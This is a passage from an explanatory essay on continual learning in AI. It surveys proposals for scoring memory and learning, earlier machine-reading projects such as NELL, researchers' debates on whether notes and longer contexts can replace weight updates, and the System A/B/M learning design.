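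Another proposal is to give more weight to the abilities that others depend on. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that under equal weights, a lack of memory counts no more than a lack of speed. A slow system can still learn, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds would base the weights mostly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, and partly on which abilities seem to make others possible.

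With the published scores, Reynolds's example weights would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, the opposite of what this argument suggests. The total rises because the weights give 14% to reasoning and 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, where GPT-5 is strong, but only 7% to long-term storage, where it scores zero. Reynolds presents these weights only as an illustration and recommends reporting the equal-weight score alongside. Still, the example shows that weights drawn from human tests can hide the storage problem even more than equal weights do.

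Reynolds's second proposal addresses storage directly. A tester teaches the system something, checks at once that it has learned it, and tests it again in fresh sessions after 24, 72 and 168 hours. For each delay, the retention is

score after the delay ÷ score straight after teaching

with a maximum of 1. Suppose a system gets 80% right at first, then 60%, 40% and 20%. Its retention is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.5 on average. Dividing by the first score separates forgetting from failing to learn in the first place. It also gives credit for partial retention, which a pass-or-fail test does not. Reynolds suggests that people might retain around 85% after a day and 70% after a week, but these are rough guesses, and the paper doesn't test any AI system.

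### Profiles instead of a score

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn against relying on the total score. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties but gives no total score. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

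The framework treats learning and memory as separate faculties. A system that can recall old facts but can't take in a correction has a learning problem, while one that takes in the correction and later forgets it has a memory problem. Memory also includes remembering to do something at the right moment, such as buying milk when you reach the shop. The technician needs this ability to recall the warning when high glucose results appear, without anyone mentioning it.

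Scoring a system takes three stages:

1. Test it on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. They should also vary in format and difficulty.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.
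3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile with a separate score for each ability, which are not averaged. For example, a system might beat 95% of people at reasoning but only 5% at learning. The second stage would also supply the human scores that CL-bench and OOLONG lack. But the framework is so far only a plan. The paper's profiles are of imaginary systems, and it gives no scores for real ones.

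One reason is a shortage of suitable tests. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and add that many of the good tests are public, so models may have trained on them. This is their judgement of the field, not a count of tests. Continual Learning Bench, which measures part of what they mean by learning, came out three months later.

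To fill the gaps, Google ran a contest on Kaggle, its platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests in those four areas and in executive functions (Burnell and Kelly, 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI*). Entrants had a month, until 16 April, and could try their tests on leading models. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant's account, describes the problem as telling whether a model has solved something new or is matching patterns from its training. Google planned to announce the winners on 1 June. Even excellent entries would supply only the tasks for the first stage, and someone would still have to give those tasks to a representative sample of people.

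### With or without the notebook?

Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, whereas the storage tests in *A Definition of AGI* require tools to be off. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their systems work, that the parts may be hard to separate, and that a model's score without its tools is a poor measure of the product people use. A model with a good memory system could therefore score zero on storage in *A Definition of AGI* but score well on memory in Burnell and colleagues' framework.

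They admit that testing whole systems has drawbacks. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory of history. The score also depends on the harness, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3. They require at least that the people in the comparison get the same tools. For the technician, this would mean comparing a model with a notes file to a person with a notebook.

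Reynolds suggests running each test three times: with all the usual aids, with damaged aids and with none. In an invented example, one system's recall score falls from 80% to 45% with damaged aids and to 20% with none, while another's falls only to 70% and then 65%. Reynolds considers the aids an extension of the second system's abilities but a substitute for something the first system lacks.

This test is useful for a laboratory that wants to know what happens when its database fails. It is a bit harsh as a test of intelligence, since a person who loses her notebook also loses whatever she had only written down. But the technician would still have her general understanding of analysers, including what she learned on the job, while a model with fixed weights would keep only what it learned in training before its release.

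### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot from short tests because human mental abilities are correlated. Someone who does well on abstract puzzles will probably also do well on many other mental tasks, so testers can use the puzzles to learn something about abilities they didn't test. Nobody has shown that language models' abilities are correlated in the same way.

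*A Definition of AGI* includes a working-memory question in which the test-taker reads "Apple, 9, Truck, 3, Lamp, 6" and must then say which number came after "Truck". For a person, this takes up much of the limited working memory that reading and reasoning also need. A language model has the whole list in its context and can look up the answer with attention. It does succeed at the task, but that is little evidence of how well it reasons. Mancoridis and colleagues raised a similar worry about giving models exams written for people.

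Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection, saying that reasoning puzzles predict other abilities in people but may not do so in AI systems. That is partly why they give every ability equal weight and treat the puzzles as a direct measure of abstract reasoning instead of a sign of overall intelligence. This is a fair reply, but it makes the total less informative. If each test measures only its own ability, GPT-5's total of 57% summarises the tests it took but doesn't predict much about how it would do on others.

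The objection applies even more to Reynolds's weights, which come directly from correlations among people. Reynolds acknowledges this and proposes replacing the weights once researchers have weakened one ability at a time in AI systems and measured the effect on the others.

Burnell and colleagues reply that their framework is about what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses. For example, a language model receives text as tokens and doesn't have to recognise letters on a page as people do, so they ask only that it understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on the page. They also want several kinds of task for each faculty, because an odd format can itself raise or lower a score. But they agree that researchers still have to show how strength in each faculty relates to performance in real work. Until then, a laboratory would learn more by testing the model on the laboratory's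 own manuals and faults.

### Storing is not yet learning

Even a perfect storage score might not show whether a system learns from its experiences, which matters most. In the blog post *Continual Learning*, Henning argues that a system could reliably write facts to an external memory and read them back without learning in this sense. To learn, it would also have to generalise from what it has stored and adapt to a changing world. For example, a model could keep a flawless record of a hundred analyser faults and still be no better at handling the next one.

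Some of the storage tests require more than recall. In one, the user mentions a new weight, and a week later the system has to use it, without a reminder, to calculate the user's body mass index. In another, the system has to carry out a data-cleaning procedure it learned in an earlier session. But the user states the fact or procedure outright, so the system never has to work out a rule from several experiences. A system could earn all 10 points and still be unable to learn to recognise a failing lamp from the shape of a calibration curve, as the technician has. Continual Learning Bench comes closer to testing this ability because its agents have to discover the hidden structure.

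Henning also concludes from GPT-5's score of zero that there is no progress in continual learning to extrapolate from, so nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. The zero is too little evidence for this, because it describes only two released models on tests they could not pass without changing their weights or using outside memory. Doc-to-LoRA and Google's sleep method have already stored new text in a model's weights in experiments, with partial success. A graded measure like Reynolds's retention index could show whether such methods are improving.

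## Do the missing parts need a new design?

Current language models might be developed into a system that can do all six of the technician's steps, or that system may need a different design. Before modern language models existed, several teams tried to build a machine that learns from text.

### Three earlier machine readers

Project Halo aimed to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions about much of science and explain its answers. Vulcan, the company of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, funded it. In a pilot that began in 2003, three teams of specialists translated about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook by hand into logical statements and rules. Their programs then answered unseen exam questions about as well as the median student, but the programs hadn't read the textbook themselves. The translation cost about $10,000 per page. At that rate, translating the technician's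 manual would cost $2 million. Allen's research institute later pursued a similar goal with a program called Aristo. In 2019, Aristo, which by then relied largely on language models, scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in a science exam for 13- and 14-year-olds.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, started its Machine Reading Program in 2009 to automate the translation of ordinary text into formal statements that a reasoning program could use. In an early test, the systems read news about American football and recorded who played, who won and the scores. People had to define these relations in advance, so each new subject needed a new set. Such a system would have missed the warning about cold reagent unless someone had already defined a relation between temperature and calibration.

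NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, came closest to a complete reader. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started it in January 2010, and it ran continuously for years. It began with a few hundred categories and relations and about a dozen examples of each. Every day it searched web pages for more facts, then used them to get better at finding others. For example, if the phrase "mayor of" often came before the names of cities already on its list, it treated other names after that phrase as probable cities. It collected tens of millions of candidate facts but assigned high confidence to only a small fraction of them.

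NELL's mistakes could also lead to more mistakes. It once classified internet cookies as baked goods, and because people delete both cookies and files, it then classified computer files as baked goods too. The researchers began to correct it regularly. In 2015, they reported that it had learned no useful new countries for a year, but had not detected this and was still searching for them.

Language models now comprehend text better than these projects did, and they can read a manual without a hand-made translation or a list of relations. But NELL kept what it read and used it to read the next page. A chatbot with fixed weights can do this only within its context or with the help of notes.

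### Longer contexts and more training

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks present methods may be enough. He explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has. The model then learns from its context, which Amodei compares to a weaker, shorter-term form of learning on the job. His main example is programming, where a new employee may need six months to learn a company's code, but a model can read the code into its context. He says customers rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year.

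Amodei calls making contexts longer an engineering problem. To use earlier tokens efficiently, a model has to store their keys and values for every layer. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, has 80 layers, each with eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes:

80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 ≈ 330,000 bytes per token

A million tokens would take up about 330 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights. Patel wonders whether six months of experience would need a context of 10 or 100 million tokens. A context of 100 million tokens would take up about 33 terabytes for each user. Newer designs can store much less per token, but the total still grows with everything the model reads.

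Accuracy also tends to fall as contexts get longer. Amodei suggests this may happen because developers train models on shorter contexts than they offer to customers.

Amodei sees a good chance that Anthropic or others will solve continual learning within a year or two, but he thinks models can get most of the way without it. Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a human video editor who had worked with him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, with odds of about 50/50.

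His colleague Sholto Douglas went further, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer quotes the prediction, and gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces it to the No Priors podcast. At the start of December, no laboratory was known to have released a frontier model whose weights keep learning from use. In August, Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* still described continual learning as consisting entirely of harnesses and text files, often clumsy ones. It jokes that Claude's memory system might relate a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

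However, "satisfying" is open to interpretation. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make a kind of continual learning "quite useful over 2026 and 2027". Douglas could claim partial success if that counts as satisfying, but not if the weights themselves have to change.

### Continual learning as the main obstacle

Patel has argued against this optimism since June 2025. After spending over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, he concluded that large companies make little use of such models because the models lack basic abilities, not because managers are too cautious (Patel, 2025). He told Amodei that a model might do a 7-out-of-10 job of picking clips from a transcript, but that he can't help it improve as he could an employee.

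Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* likens passing notes between an AI system's sessions to teaching the saxophone through a series of students. One student tries to play, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries. However many students take part, none gets the practice that playing requires.

Patel's second argument is that developers can't easily train some skills in advance. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* explains that trial-and-error training works best when thousands of copies of a model can attempt the same task from the same starting point. This is easy with a coding problem, much harder with a real online shop, which would block a thousand bots, and impossible with a court case or a new business, which may take years and can't be replayed. In such fields, an AI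 would have to learn a lot from a few experiences. Those experiences come from real use, which takes 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power by Patel's estimate but does not change the model's weights.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also asks why laboratories that are supposedly close to building a human-like learner pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. Amodei answers that the environments are meant to produce general skills, and that the particular programs matter little. He recalls that OpenAI's first GPT model learned mostly from fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 did much better after training on a wide range of web pages. That explains the spending, but it doesn't show that practice on short, repeatable tasks will prepare a model to run a business.

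Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on the podcast in late 2025. He said that models generalise far worse than people, and described two students of competitive programming, one who becomes the best after 10,000 hours of practice and another who does well after only 100. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models resemble the first. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field has returned to an "age of research" after five years of advancing mainly by making models bigger.

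### Several breakthroughs, or a different source of learning

*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* collects statements in which Hassabis gives a longer list of missing parts. In one interview he named reasoning, planning in steps and sub-steps, long-term memory, and the ability to invent scientific hypotheses. He asked whether a system could have come up with the game of Go, or with relativity from what Einstein knew. On a later podcast he added continual learning and world models, which capture how the physical world works. He still put AGI "probably three to five years away". The post expresses doubt that researchers could solve so many old problems so quickly.

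Parts of this list are now dated. Models reason far better than they did then, and laboratories report new mathematical proofs. Hassabis's standard for invention is harder to meet, because he asked for new conjectures as well as proofs of existing ones.

Yann LeCun, David Silver and Richard Sutton object to the main source from which current AI systems learn. LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects human-level AI to come from systems that learn how the world works by observing it and can use that knowledge to plan. In 2025, Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, called for an "era of experience". They want agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions, with success measured by effects in the world rather than by human raters.

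Their essay illustrates what text can't supply. An agent that had learned to reason from the writings of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits. To reach Newton's explanation, it would have had to test its ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton also describe AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more through its own attempts. That is impressive evidence for learning by trial and error, but it depends on a computer checking every attempt, which is possible in mathematics. An agent learning from an analyser's manual has no such checker.

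According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his colleague Khurram Javed also think the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it has to keep changing. They call this the big world hypothesis. Sutton thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, and he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind a method called continual backprop.

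Continual backprop repeatedly resets a few of the network's least useful units to random values. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed that it helps with a different problem from forgetting, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn anything new. They trained ordinary networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. The networks were right up to 89% of the time on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th. Networks trained with continual backprop stayed able to learn. The experiment didn't test whether they could still do the old tasks, so it only weakly supports the claim that forgetting is curable.

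### Systems A, B and M

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) turn this view into a design. They object that engineers do most of the work of learning in AI by collecting the data, ordering the training stages, setting the goals and checking the results. By contrast, a toddler with a new toy might shake it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what the toy could do, and she switches between these ways of learning by herself.

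System A learns by observing. It takes a piece of data x, splits it into an input and a target, and adjusts its weights to lower the average of

loss(prediction from x_in, x_target)

Pre-training a language model is one example. System A can learn a great deal from a large dataset, but it cannot choose what to observe and has difficulty distinguishing causes from correlations. It might detect that high glucose results and cold mornings occur together without identifying the reason.

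System B learns by acting. It tries to choose the actions that bring the highest expected total of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. System B can find solutions that nobody has ever shown it, but it usually needs a huge number of attempts, and someone has to define the reward.

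Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. System A can predict what an action will do, so System B doesn't have to try everything. System A's prediction errors can also direct System B to where there is something to learn. System B can supply System A with data that passive observation would miss, for example by changing one thing to see whether another changes too.

System M controls which of Systems A and B learns, when, and from what. It receives a few summary signals rather than processing images or text itself. These signals include how uncertain the other systems are, how wrong their predictions were, and whether someone is looking straight at the agent. In response, System M connects or disconnects the other two systems, the senses and a memory of past episodes. During sleep, for instance, it would cut off the senses and muscles and replay stored episodes for Systems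 A and B to learn from.

The paper says little about reading. An appendix covers learning from other people, including verbal instruction. System M would pick out the instruction, send it to System A or B, and make them learn more from a source it trusts. With the technician's manual, an agent of this kind might work as follows:

1. System A predicts the text of page 80 badly, because the warning is new to it. System M registers the error and stores the page as an episode.
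2. System A is still unsure how much the temperature matters. System M therefore switches on System B, which runs one control sample with cold reagent and one with warm.
3. System A learns from the two results what cold reagent does to the readings.
4. When the laboratory closes, System M replays the page and both runs among older episodes, so that the weights absorb them without losing what they held before.

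Such an agent would retain the warning, test it and choose what to learn next, which are the steps current models are worst at. It would also need to judge when an experiment is safe.

### What exists and what doesn't

System M's rules would stay the same throughout the agent's life. To find good rules, Dupoux and colleagues propose imitating evolution. A set of numbers φ, like genes, determines the starting state of Systems A and B and the rules of System M. The agent then lives in a simulated environment, where A and B learn under M's control. A program scores the agent's whole life, and a search changes φ to improve later agents' scores. People would design only the environments and the scoring.

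The search needs an enormous amount of data, because each life supplies only one data point to it. Dupoux and colleagues expect it to take millions of lives, each with millions of data points of its own, or at least 10¹² data points in total. If each life lasted one day in real time, running a million of them one after another would take about 2,700 years. The simulators would therefore have to be realistic and much faster than the real world.

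Many of the pieces exist separately:

| Part | What researchers have built | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Models that predict text, images and video | Choosing its own data |
| System B | Programs that learn games and robot movements by trial and error | Learning quickly in an open-ended world |
| A and B together | MuZero and Dreamer, which learn to predict a game and plan with the predictions | Switching between ways of learning without an engineer's recipe |
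| System M | Separate methods for rewarding curiosity, replaying surprising experiences and deciding how long to think | One controller that does all of this |
| Evolution | Small experiments in learning how to learn | Developing all three systems together |

Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and say that fully autonomous learning systems are "probably decades away". They argue that current systems have missing parts, but they report no experiments with the complete design to show that it would work. Sutton's "bitter lesson", in Transformer's summary, is that general methods with a lot of computation usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking by design. Project Halo's hand-written chemistry is a good example. More general methods could also beat a fixed division into three systems, although the evolutionary search would leave many of the design's details open.

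### Can notes replace changed weights?

The strongest evidence for Amodei's view is how much models with fixed weights can already do. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, and it later solved the one problem that no AI had solved.

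No model's weights changed while it worked on these problems, so the result shows that a model can reason at a very high level without continual learning. But the improvement from 5% to 97.6% came from new models that people trained in between. Each problem also stands alone, so an AI would gain little from remembering the previous one. The result is therefore weak evidence about jobs in which each day's work depends on all the days before it.

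A mathematical proof from November is closer to such a job. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Ars Technica as saying the proof "seems to be solid". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A proof in this form is an ideal set of notes, because it records every step exactly and a program can verify it. Few other kinds of work leave such a record, and Alpöge guided the project.

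OpenAI's figures on its own research give a better idea of ordinary long tasks. In September, the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Yet a person had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The share of all attempts that succeeded without help must be even lower. If 60% of attempts succeeded, fewer than 30% would have done so without help.

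Better memory might not have prevented these interventions. An agent may need help because it lacks permission, misjudges a result or doesn't know how the team works, and only the last would clearly improve with experience. New employees also need a lot of help at first, so how much help an agent needs at the start matters less than whether it needs less by its fiftieth task. Continual Learning Bench tests for this improvement, but OpenAI's figure doesn't measure it.

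For knowledge that people can write down, notes may well be enough. Notes capture some skills badly, such as playing the saxophone or reading the technician's calibration curves. Patel's better argument is that people compress their experience as they learn, which helps them generalise to new cases. *Language Models Need Sleep* and Nested Learning try to give models something similar. Ali Behrouz, who led the Nested Learning work, told an investor that it might be all that continual learning needs, "but I doubt that".

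*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that AGI may be closer than people expect if such methods work on large models, because models already understand material well within a session and could then keep that understanding after the session ends.

### Does a model of the world need more than text?

LeCun's view is harder to test now that language models no longer learn only from text. Most leading models also train on images, and developers use trial and error to teach them to write programs and use computers. In the terms of Dupoux and colleagues, this is System A followed by System B, with engineers doing the work of System M. So the laboratories already accept part of LeCun's and Sutton's argument. They disagree with the two men about how much experience a model needs from outside the data centre, and whether it has to keep learning after release.

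Progress in computer use can be cited as evidence for either side. Amodei told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in a year and a quarter. Patel later said that progress in computer use was slow compared with coding and mathematics because it is hard to practise on real websites. He expects AIs will eventually program good copies of these websites to practise on. This solution is less promising for politics or a chemistry laboratory, where nobody knows all the rules a copy would have to follow.

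Research on internal representations is also mixed, since some models tracked beakers or board positions but the taxi model's map was incoherent. The grounding argument doesn't settle the matter either, because a word can refer to a reagent even if the model represents the reagent's behavior poorly.

A system can probably learn a lot from the text of the technician's manual, because its writers have already done the experiments. The text helps least with what they left out, such as how the analyser handles knee fluid.

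### Can a system learn how to learn?

In a sense, language models have already learned how to learn. Their ability to learn from context emerged from training on text prediction, without anyone programming it. Amodei recalls that early models, given a list of house sizes and prices they hadn't seen in training, continued the pattern by roughly fitting a line to it. He thinks broader training should keep improving this ability. In SEAL, a model learned to write better notes for its own training, which shows on a small scale that a model can also improve how it updates its weights.

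But people still decided that SEAL should study those passages, and supplied the questions that showed which notes worked. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who has written a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that to learn as humans do, a system would also have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and add what it learns without overwriting the rest. He said that Nested Learning doesn't do this and probably just makes a model forget a little less. Andrew Lampinen, whose experiments compared fine-tuning with learning in context, thinks continual learning researchers long worked on the wrong problems. His paper *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026) also reports a growing sense that continual learning is one of the areas where AI is furthest behind people.

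AI agents might offer another route to System M by taking over the work of the engineers who choose data and plan training. A laboratory's models could then improve without human teachers, even though each released model had fixed weights. OpenAI's research intern is a step in that direction, but people still set its research priorities. This route would also be a slow way to teach a model about one hospital's analyser.

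Dupoux and colleagues propose testing learning itself by comparing AI systems with people on how many tries they take to learn a new video game and how many hours of exposure they take to learn a language. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that fixed weights are less of a handicap in learning new games than one might expect, although the games are small and Astra had trained on far more data than any human player. People remain well ahead in learning language, since even the best BabyLM models had to go over their text many times.
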